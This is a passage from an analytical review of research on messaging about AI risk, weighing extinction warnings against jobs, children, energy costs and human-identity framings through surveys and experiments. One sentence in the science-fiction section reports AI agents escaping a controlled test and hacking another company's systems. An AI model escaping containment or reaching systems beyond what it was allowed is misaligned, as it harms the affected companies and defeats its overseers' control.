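The premise about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they defend themselves by holding on to their self-esteem and existing worldview. Someone who hears "everyone dies" would therefore notice the message and then play it down or reject it. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and still act on it.

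If the theory applies here, people should reject the message once they have heard it. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a relevant randomised survey experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

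The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". If people protected themselves by dismissing the thought of death, this article should have raised perceived risk the least.

Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect. They may have reacted defensively, as Trippenbach and colleagues expect, or they may have noticed that the article was one-sided.

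The experiment also gives modest support to MIRI's third reason. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Support for a federal AI regulator was highest after the hopeful article, though the three articles did not differ significantly on that question. Fear may therefore do more to build support for drastic measures than for ordinary ones. But the experiment used only one article per emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results, and Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

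The theory also predicts that people will avoid the message in the first place. That prediction matters more for an entertainment audience, but Johanna's experiment can't test it because her participants had agreed to read an article.

Some of the evidence that Trippenbach and colleagues present fits badly with this premise. They point to the strong public response to stories of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These stories are among the most painful reminders of death, yet people sought them out. Trippenbach and colleagues explain, plausibly, that any parent can imagine losing a child. But if that personal connection is enough to overcome the fear of death, then fear of death is not the main obstacle.

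Suppose an AI system's ability at some task doubles every six months. After five years, it is 1,024 times the starting level. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute gain every six months would predict 11 times. Experiments have found that even highly educated people who know about this error make it. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that scenarios like *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI speeds up its own development, feel unrealistic and are easy to dismiss.

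Some people dismissed the Center for AI Safety's statement because the danger seemed far off. In 2023 researchers asked Americans whether they agreed with it and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the answers of the 31% who did not, 21.6% of whom said that AI was not a threat yet. Many of them seemed to think this was reason enough to dismiss the statement, and one remarked that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. They may have misjudged the speed of progress, as the premise predicts, or assumed that society can deal with a danger when it arrives.

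People have become more aware of how fast AI is developing, and 64% of Americans now say it is developing too fast. Fewer viewers are therefore likely to reject a warning because they think AI isn't progressing.

A more basic problem is that underestimating growth should weaken every warning about the future, including warnings about jobs, which did best in the MaxDiff test, so it can't explain why extinction did worst. The claim "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" doesn't depend on a growth rate either. Growth matters when a presenter wants to explain the urgency, and comparing what AI could do two years ago with what it can do now will probably work better than showing an exponential curve.

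The premise about personal links comes from the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so viewers have no experience to connect it to. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with nuclear war, which people could imagine in the early 1980s because many remembered the bombed cities of World War II.

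The effect is about memory, so it doesn't by itself show that people don't worry about things they can't relate to themselves. The answers Rethink Priorities collected do suggest that distance matters. The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems were more important. Many named climate change, war or pandemics, often because those were already happening. Younger people were more likely than older people to say other problems were more important (43% to 28%). The statement partly prompted the comparison by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, and a scriptwriter can easily leave them out.

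Good writing can also reduce the distance. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two randomised experiments, one about science funding and one about satellites, with a target of 300 people per group. Participants either gave personal details and spent six or seven minutes writing a story with an AI tool, read an expert's story, or did a placebo writing task. The researchers found that the personalised stories made distant policy risks feel close. A film can't use each viewer's details, but it can use details many viewers share, such as a school run or a night shift.

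Distance in time is harder for a writer to overcome. Older viewers may expect to die before a danger that seems decades away arrives, and setting the story in the near future would add a prediction about when the danger will arrive.

Personal distance is still the best supported of the three obstacles, but it is as much a reason to find a personal way into the subject as to drop it.

### Studies of extinction warnings

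Apart from Johanna's experiment, most of the direct evidence comes from small studies without a control group. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich studied a different question in much larger randomised experiments, with 10,800 people according to Neuroscience News. They found that warnings about extinction did not distract people from present harms.

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks. The Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch people each, and each group saw one real media item. Seven items were articles and three were videos: a warning from Elon Musk, a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking, and one by the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie. Before and after seeing the item, participants ranked the events that could cause human extinction within a century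 and estimated the probability that AI would.

The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On the ranking question, an average of 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it for the first time, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos did better than articles.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Participants answered the same questions twice, with a warning about AI in between, and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The ranking measure also counts the lists on which AI rose but not those on which it fell, so it would show an effect even if some people simply gave a slightly different list the second time.

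With 50 people per item, the results can't show which video or article works best, because a figure of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Readers of Otto's summary still argued over why the CNN segment did so well. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the segment was an interview with a documentary maker, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. The study did not measure how long any effect lasted.

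In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study with 100 Americans. Twenty were his friends and family, and the other 80 were paid participants recruited through the survey website Prolific. Each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI, which took three minutes on average, including the questions. After reading, 79% said they were more concerned: 27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more.

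Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their level of concern, rather than measuring it before and after, and people often judge such changes badly. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned", which suggested to readers which answer was expected. There was no control group. The 79% therefore shows little more than that most readers found the texts worrying.

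The differences between the texts are more interesting, though they could be due to chance. Wilson scored answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned":

| Text | Average change in concern | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A story in which people gradually lose control of AI | 1.88 | 4 min 11 s |
| A summary of experts' warnings, including extinction | 1.52 | 1 min 37 s |
| An analogy with an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a huge company | 1.36 | 3 min 11 s |
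| An explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally | 1.24 | 3 min 5 s |

Only 25 people read each text. If all four texts worked equally well, differences this large would still turn up by chance about 18% of the time. If the differences are real, a study would need a little over 200 readers to have a good chance of detecting them. The story that came first opens modestly, with an AI system sending a threatening message to a rival company's lawyer by mistake, and gradually becomes alarming. It also took readers more than twice as long as the experts' warnings, and an entertainment audience might not have finished it.

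Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Respondents chose from broad ranges, so the median moved up by one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

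Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. But the speaker helped run the study, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on extinction. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so the results may leave out people who were put off by the talk.

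### Searches for "AI extinction" and "AI suicide"

All of these participants had agreed to hear the message. To find out what people look up on their own, Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025 using Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a phrase relative to others.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and barely changed during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI suicide" had larger peaks in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news coverage of the deaths of a Belgian man, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the coverage of Raine's death.

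Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile, react to the news and don't predict lasting mobilisation. The search terms may also miss some concern about extinction, because few people who worry about it would type "AI extinction". Someone who had just watched a video might search for "will AI kill us" or the title of a book. People may also look up a tragedy out of curiosity or grief without becoming more worried about AI. And the comparison sets news stories about named teenagers against an open letter and a summit, so the gap may reflect the power of stories about individuals more than the weakness of extinction as a theme.

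The data also end before 2026, when a good deal changed. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys that asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI unprompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

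With 300 people in each survey, the latest rise of ten points has a margin of error of about seven points. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and it trusts the trend more than the 34% figure. It suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of incidents involving out-of-control AI caused the recent rise, which would mean that events had more effect than any choice of wording.

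National polls from September 2026 also show widespread concern. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that, of 2,064 adults polled by Politico, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, combines all three groups, although seeing a "moderate risk" is not quite the same as being afraid. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Viewers may therefore find a story in which criminals or a government misuse AI easier to believe than one in which AI acts alone, although it leads them towards different remedies.

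The fear has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and now, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Politico's poll shows a narrower gap, with 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right seeing at least a moderate risk. An extinction message can still reach conservatives, but three years of warnings have not made more of them concerned.

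These polls are compatible with the message's last place in the MaxDiff test because the questions were different. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that people rated "extinction" among the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Someone may consider extinction an excellent reason not to develop advanced AI and still be more likely to sign a petition about their job.

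### The science fiction objection

Many advocates worry that talk of extinction sounds like a film plot. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine losing control, but fear that killer robots and heroes make an AI takeover seem like something from a superhero film. Wilson says the people he talks to often see catastrophic risk as far-fetched science fiction.

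When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, only 2.9%, or about ten people, mentioned science fiction. Others may have had the same thought and worded it differently, since 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction and one respondent spoke of "catastrophic fairy tales". Another respondent correctly pointed out that being a popular subject in fiction doesn't make something likely to happen, but it doesn't make it unlikely either.

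Real events are the best answer to this objection. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Adding that incident to a script made catastrophic risk seem plausible to focus groups, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). A presenter can now begin with a real event and mention the films openly.

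A large gap still remains between a hacked company and the end of humanity, and viewers may reasonably conclude that people caught the problem in time. The presenter has to explain why a more capable system might be harder to catch or stop. In the Rethink Priorities study, 8.8% of those who disagreed thought AI would remain under human control, and one asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. A video will probably do more good by spending a minute answering this question than by spending it on how everyone might die.

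### The advertising objection

Another objection is that extinction warnings make AI companies' products look impressive. A system that could end humanity must be very powerful, and customers and investors want powerful systems. Morris sorts claims about AI by whether they present it as good or bad, how capable they make it seem, and how fast they say it will progress. "Hype" and "doom" differ only on the first, since both present AI as very capable and advancing rapidly. She warns that doom stories may lead the public to overestimate what AI can do.

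Extinction warnings have a serious credibility problem when they come from the people selling the product. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and went on building more powerful systems, so a viewer may well suspect a sales pitch. The problem is much smaller when MIRI gives the warning, because it wants governments to shut down those companies' main projects.

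Even if the warnings work as advertising, they have not made the public trust the companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken just after the September warnings, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Only 11% called AI's impact on society positive, and 39% called it negative. The poll doesn't rule out a commercial benefit, because investors and business customers may have reacted differently and people can keep using a chatbot from a company they distrust.

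Loss of control also has an advantage over extinction as an opening line because it can make the warning less flattering to the AI company. "This AI is so powerful that it could end the world" is nearly a boast, while "The company doesn't know how to control what it's building" describes a defect that no company would want to advertise.

Morris also warns that frightening stories could move someone to violence. She cites the person who attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early 2026 and tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. One attack can't show how often warnings have this effect, and almost no one who hears them turns violent. But a video that tells people a few named individuals are about to kill their children should also tell them how to press for a change in the law. Otherwise, it gives those it convinces a target and no lawful way to act.

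## Jobs, children and relationships as the message

Advocates who decide against opening with extinction usually turn to everyday harms, the ones people already see or expect soon. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. But everyday harms range from lost jobs to higher electricity bills, and a script can open with only one or two.

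### The MaxDiff test

Jobs ranked first and children near the top in the MaxDiff test that ranked existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test online with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, and for each one they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act.

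That makes 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,500 per message. If the choices were independent, the margin of error on an average message's score would be about 0.02, on a scale from −1 to +1. The real margin is somewhat wider because each person made 15 choices, but the test was still large enough to separate strong messages from weak ones.

| Theme | Result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
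| Jobs | Highest average | People over 65 with adult children |
| Children | High average, with the least variation between messages | People over 65 with adult children; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as least persuasive, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
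| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth |

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results are less uniform. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, who make up a large part of the audience for online video. If that age group was about 12% of the sample, as it is of American adults, it had only about 125 people. Two themes would then need scores roughly 0.06 apart for anyone to be confident of their order. A creator with a young audience therefore can't conclude much from the fourth place, but shouldn't assume that the test ruled out extinction as a message for those viewers.

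The test has bigger limitations than its sample. Like any MaxDiff ranking, it doesn't measure changes in concern. It also had no control group and didn't track whether participants went on to act. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, researchers who tested real climate adverts on Facebook warn that people's stated preferences don't always match what they do. Clicks on AI safety messages would show little more than attention, but advocates could at least count petition signatures.

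Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one message can change how strong a theme appears. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the mental health average. Without it the theme averaged zero, because participants chose the other two messages as best and as worst almost equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than tactic, such as stating a risk, citing a consensus or telling a story, and the consistency of the children messages supports this. They could be more confident if each theme had ten messages.

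Jobs beat five other themes in the test but may not be the best theme available, because the test had no messages about scams, misinformation or electricity bills. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports a survey of 403 Americans, also from October 2025, that asked how concerned they were about 16 possible problems. Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third and job losses fourth. The top three were clearly ahead of nearly everything else, though authoritarian control's lead over job losses is somewhat uncertain.

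Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media to make the public care more about AI. They want a message that works, which gives them a reason to test honestly, but they had also argued at length that extinction messages fail. A useful check would be to repeat the test with the three extinction sentences written by people who prefer that message.

### A British trial of different harms

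Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes a plan by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, to randomly show people messages about different harms from AI, such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. Researchers would then record what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

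*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, reports a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. Extinction did least to make people willing to act, which agrees with the American MaxDiff test despite the different country and method. If the researchers kept to their planned eight conditions, each group had about 430 people, and the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of up to seven points. The exact order of the harms in the middle is therefore probably unreliable.

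Jobs did not come first in every study. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a protest in London, mentions Social Change Lab research which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That finding is about how threatening AI seems, while the MaxDiff question was about taking action. The MaxDiff item on weapons also described AI helping somebody to build a weapon of mass destruction, which is harder to film than a drone that picks its own targets. The test ended just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, so the modest score for weapons doesn't include any effect of the film.

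### The five-country survey

Trippenbach and colleagues chose their themes after a larger survey. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those polled, 60% were worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. People ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

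Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that better-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them, while people with less money and power see it as one more thing being done to them. A focus group participant in Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" just "see dollar signs". If this explanation is right, viewers will hear a message about jobs as a message about who benefits too, whether or not the scriptwriter intended it.

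The foundation repeated the survey in Sweden a year later with the research organisation Futurion. Futurion (2026) found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed earlier, and most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. They expected healthcare to be one of the few things AI would improve. Swedes may be gloomier than other Europeans, or everyone may have become gloomier in the year between the surveys.

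#### Two groups that might act

Trippenbach and colleagues also used the five-country survey to look for people who might take action on AI. Participants answered 15 questions by placing themselves between two opposing statements. Because many of the answers overlapped, the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into a smaller number of independent scales. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping groups and assigns each person to the group they most probably belong to.

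To decide how many clouds to use, they relied on the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of people. A lower value is better, so extra groups have to improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The method gave 20 groups. The researchers picked out five whose members worried about AI or their own jobs and also had a habit of civic action, and concentrated on two of these.

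They call the first "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and estimate it includes 20.2 million people across the five countries. These are mostly educated, mid-level office workers, often in technical roles, who use AI a great deal and protest much more often than average. They are twice as likely as others to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

There are an estimated 31.2 million "World Guardians". They are slightly older, better off and socially progressive, and feel less threatened at work. Many worry about future generations and about AI making decisions in war (57%) or politics (54%), and 60% think there is too little regulation.

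The two groups together would be roughly one adult in nine in these countries. That could be plenty for a petition, but the groups are less useful to a video producer than they seem. Dividing about 10,000 people into 20 groups gives an average of 500 members per group, or 100 per country, and a different set of 15 questions might have produced different groups. The researchers also selected these two groups for being worried and politically active, so their readiness to act partly reflects how they were chosen. The MaxDiff results don't show which messages work on them.

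Both groups also follow the news closely, which makes them easier to reach through journalism than most people. Someone who watches only comedy and sport is probably in neither group. Making entertainment may be an unnecessarily indirect way to reach World Guardians, because they already watch national and local television news.

### Jobs

Job loss is easy to explain, and most people know somebody who has been through it. Trippenbach and colleagues think people fear losing their dignity as well as their pay. They point out that Americans worried about AI and work when unemployment was only 4.2%. That is weak evidence, since people can fear losing a salary they still have. Their focus groups are better evidence, because participants kept talking about respect and being replaceable.

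A scene could show a translator whose agency asks her to correct a machine's drafts for half her old fee. She still has a job, so she won't appear in unemployment statistics, but viewers will see at once what she has lost. The scene also doesn't depend on a forecast that might turn out wrong.

Many viewers may be picturing a son or a granddaughter when they hear about jobs. The strongest response to the jobs messages came from people over 65 with adult children, and most people in that age group have presumably retired. In the survey that Travis M. describes, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. These results don't fit the usual explanation that jobs messages appeal to people because job losses would affect them personally. If viewers are thinking of their families, a story about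 a young person who can't find a first job could be a better opening than "your job is next". Nobody appears to have tested the two against each other, although 60% of the students in the five-country survey feared that they would struggle to find work.

The theme's main weakness is that people in the same focus groups rarely connected the risk to politics. They cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is hard to reconcile with the MaxDiff result, in which jobs messages did best when people were asked what would make them act politically. The MaxDiff participants may have chosen the message that worried them most and paid little attention to whether it would make them act.

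People support political remedies when somebody names them. Horton (2026), in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*, reports a King's College London survey in which more than two thirds of British workers were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, more than half of every group in the survey backed both government-guaranteed retraining and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Simperl (2026), in *More fear than hope*, a talk on British attitudes, adds that majorities favour slowing down to protect jobs, but warns that the public isn't paying nearly as much attention to AI as specialists are. A video about jobs therefore has to mention a law or a policy, because viewers left to find a remedy themselves will probably think of a personal one, such as an evening course.

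#### Experiments with job-loss messages

Randomised experiments are less encouraging about the jobs theme than the MaxDiff ranking is. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in professions from software engineering to nursing by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the warnings made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses.

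Moving the date closer did not make the warning more effective. Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Each group had only about 600 people, so the difference between 2060 and 2026 may be chance, but the study does not support the common advice to make a threat sound imminent. The study is dated, though, because in 2024 a warning that AI would threaten jobs within two years probably sounded far-fetched, and viewers who now use AI at work might take it more seriously.

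A second set of experiments suggests that job-loss messages may make people less willing to act. Andreas Raff of the University of Vienna and his colleagues had people read about a future in which AI destroyed more jobs than it created, or the reverse. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that people who read the job-loss version trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically with AI. The British experiment had 1,202 participants, and a second one in the United States was of similar size. ScienceBlog describes the British effect as very large.

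The researchers compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so the hopeful version may have caused as much of the difference as the gloomy one. They also told participants how the future would turn out, which left little reason to think politics could change it. A message that presents job losses as a choice companies and governments are making could have a different effect. Relatedly, the FrameWorks Institute's guide to talking about AI recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm.

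How well a jobs message works also depends on the economy. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs probably raised the score for jobs in their test. In Britain, 54% of adults were worried about employment in June 2026, up 13 points in a year, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026). But the labour market was also slowing, and one in eight employers had made redundancies over the past year. Some of the worried adults would blame AI and others would blame the government. A jobs message will probably get more attention in a recession, but it will also compete with more explanations for why people are out of work.

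### Children and relationships

The three messages about children had similar scores in the MaxDiff test. This consistency matters to a scriptwriter almost as much as a high average, because it suggests that the theme doesn't depend on one perfect line. People without children ranked the theme second. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Americans of both parties care about children's safety.

Parents were already uneasy before Adam Raine's death became widely known. In the June 2025 survey, 52% said they would be worried if their child became friends with an AI, and about two thirds would worry about a romantic relationship. (Seismic Foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), gives 67%, and the later paper gives 69%.) By October, focus group participants kept bringing up Raine and Sewell Setzer as examples of the worst that could happen.

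Those stories are powerful partly because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using it, while accepting that it may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. A video that leaves parents believing that chatbots often drive teenagers to suicide has misled them, even if each fact in it is correct. It also makes it easier for companies to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic, which Trippenbach and colleagues list among the ways their strategy could fail. A presenter can avoid most of the problem by saying how many cases are known and then explaining why the companies' safeguards failed in them.

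The evidence for "relationships" as a theme is weaker than it looks. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend "Children & Relationships" as a single theme, but they tested messages only under the heading of children. The case for adult relationships rests on polls like the one in which 60% of some 10,000 participants worried about AI replacing relationships. That was three points more than worried about unemployment, a gap unlikely to be due to chance in a sample that large. But most people who worry about this are probably worried for others rather than themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which only 7% of single young American adults said they would be open to an AI romantic partner, and 1% of young adults already had an AI friend.

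The relationship theme may be better at holding attention than at raising concern. In the five-country survey, half of Americans and 37% of French people considered a partner's deep emotional or romantic relationship with an AI the same as infidelity. A podcast host could spend an hour on whether it is, since listeners need no technical knowledge to answer and couples will disagree. But listeners could enjoy the argument and finish the episode no more worried than before.

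Some research has found that adults who confide more in AI companions, and rely on them because they have few friends offline, tend to have lower wellbeing. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy, so a presenter shouldn't tell viewers that the chatbot caused the unhappiness.

Participants disliked the therapist line, a first-person story about mental health. But it was one sentence long, with no name and no event, while the stories that drew worldwide attention were about particular teenagers and what had happened to them. The result is weak evidence about how a ten-minute story would do. A scriptwriter who has only one sentence should probably state the danger plainly, because in the MaxDiff test, stating a risk worked better for both jobs and children than emotional storytelling or citing what other people think.

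### Power bills, data centres and the environment

None of the six MaxDiff themes was about the cost of living, although prices were Americans' top economic worry in 2026. Advocates can connect AI to that worry through data centres, because they use large amounts of electricity and households fear having to pay for it. This could make AI more salient without making people care more about AI in general.

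Support for a message depends heavily on the remedy it proposes. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* polled 1,000 registered voters in early December 2025. One statement called for building data centres in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies pay their fair share. Its net support (support minus opposition) was +44. Another called for slowing or stopping construction because data centres drain local energy, raise costs and make billionaires richer, and its net support was only +4. The second statement might do better today, because the poll came before much of the opposition to data centres in 2026. The statements also differ in tone, and the one about billionaires may have put off some voters who would like fewer data centres.

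Companies can meet a demand for fair payment by paying, and MIRI is wary of softer messages because they allow this kind of remedy. Separate evidence is needed on whether worrying about everyday harms leads people to wider concerns about AI.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a randomised test of the environmental version in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigning 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two positive texts said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies. Two negative texts said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI's total use could come to rival that of the Netherlands or Sweden. One text of each kind cited a scientist and the other a news article, but the type of source made almost no difference.

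Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table gives the change compared with the group that read nothing.

| Question | Group that read nothing | After a positive text | After a negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good or bad for the environment? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

People's beliefs changed about five times as much as their support for regulation. A few sentences moved the average participant from mildly hopeful about AI and the environment to fairly pessimistic, but support for regulation rose by less than 3% of the scale. Most people already favoured stricter regulation, which left less room for an increase.

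The drop in support for regulation after positive texts is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. It missed the 5% significance threshold (p = 0.069) even with one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The rise after negative texts was significant (p = 0.027), but would have narrowly missed the threshold on a stricter two-sided test. Positive texts that cited the news did lower support by a statistically significant six points. Cheerful messages about green AI may make people a little less keen on regulation, but it is reasonable to wait for a larger study before saying so on camera.

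The negative texts had wider effects than the positive ones. People who read them became more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, by 10.5 points, and planned to use chatbots less. The positive texts had no such general effect on people's view of humanity's future. Brodeur and colleagues point out a likely reason: the positive texts were about heating and cooling buildings, while the negative ones were about AI as a whole, including ChatGPT. Because the texts differed in subject as well as tone, the experiment can't show that bad news about AI has wider effects than good news.

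Participants also felt less well informed after reading any of the texts. Brodeur and colleagues think many had never considered AI's own energy use together with the energy it might save. A presenter who raises the subject should expect the same reaction and mention both.

Engagious found that conservative and liberal focus groups both responded well to a script that opened with data centres alongside jobs, harm to children and privacy. A presenter who blames data centres for viewers' latest electricity bills needs local figures to show how much of the increase comes from data centres, because energy prices also rose during the conflict with Iran. Viewers who catch the presenter exaggerating about their own bills have little reason to believe the rest of the script.

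## Human identity, creative work and corporate power as the message

Some objections to AI have little to do with bills, lost jobs or dangerous chatbots. People also dislike the thought of a machine writing songs or consoling a child, even when nobody can point to any damage, and many resent the few people who own the machines. Advocates have built three kinds of message on these feelings:

- The human framing: AI is replacing people in things they ought to do themselves, such as teaching, raising children and keeping one another company.
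- The artists' framing: companies built AI out of other people's writing, music and images without asking or paying, and now compete with them.
- The corporate-power framing: a few companies and their owners are using AI to gain wealth and control at everyone else's expense.

A single campaign can draw on human identity, creative work and corporate power, but they are different complaints. If a record company paid every musician whose songs it used to train a music generator, that would answer most of the musicians' complaint. A listener who thinks songs should come from people would still object, and so would someone who thinks the record company has too much power. If a public broadcaster then took over the generator, the worry about corporate power would mostly go away, but the listener would still object.

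Campaigners have used each of these framings. The Future of Life Institute closes a television advert with "Protect what's human, regulate AI", as Combs reports in *'Protect what's human'* (2026). In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of near-silent recordings whose track titles form the sentence "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page, the campaign group Ekō accuses "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of treating the whole world as a laboratory.

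The framings also lead audiences to want different remedies, which matters a great deal to anyone whose real worry is advanced AI.

| Framing | What would satisfy a convinced viewer | What that would do about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Rules that keep people in certain roles, such as teacher or therapist | Not much, since a company could obey them and still build superintelligence for other purposes |
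| Artists | Consent and payment for training material | Very little, apart from raising companies' costs |
| Corporate power | Taxes, fines, break-ups, or a regulator that can stop a company | Depends on the remedy: a regulator could block a dangerous system, while a break-up might leave more companies racing to build one |

### The "Protect What's Human" campaign

The Future of Life Institute launched its adverts on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The press release, Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026), announced that the institute would spend up to $8 million. The institute wanted to bring AI into the 2026 elections and to show that politicians disagreed with their own voters about regulating it. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online adverts,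 according to the local news site Cardinal & Pine. That is roughly 14 cents per adult in the state.

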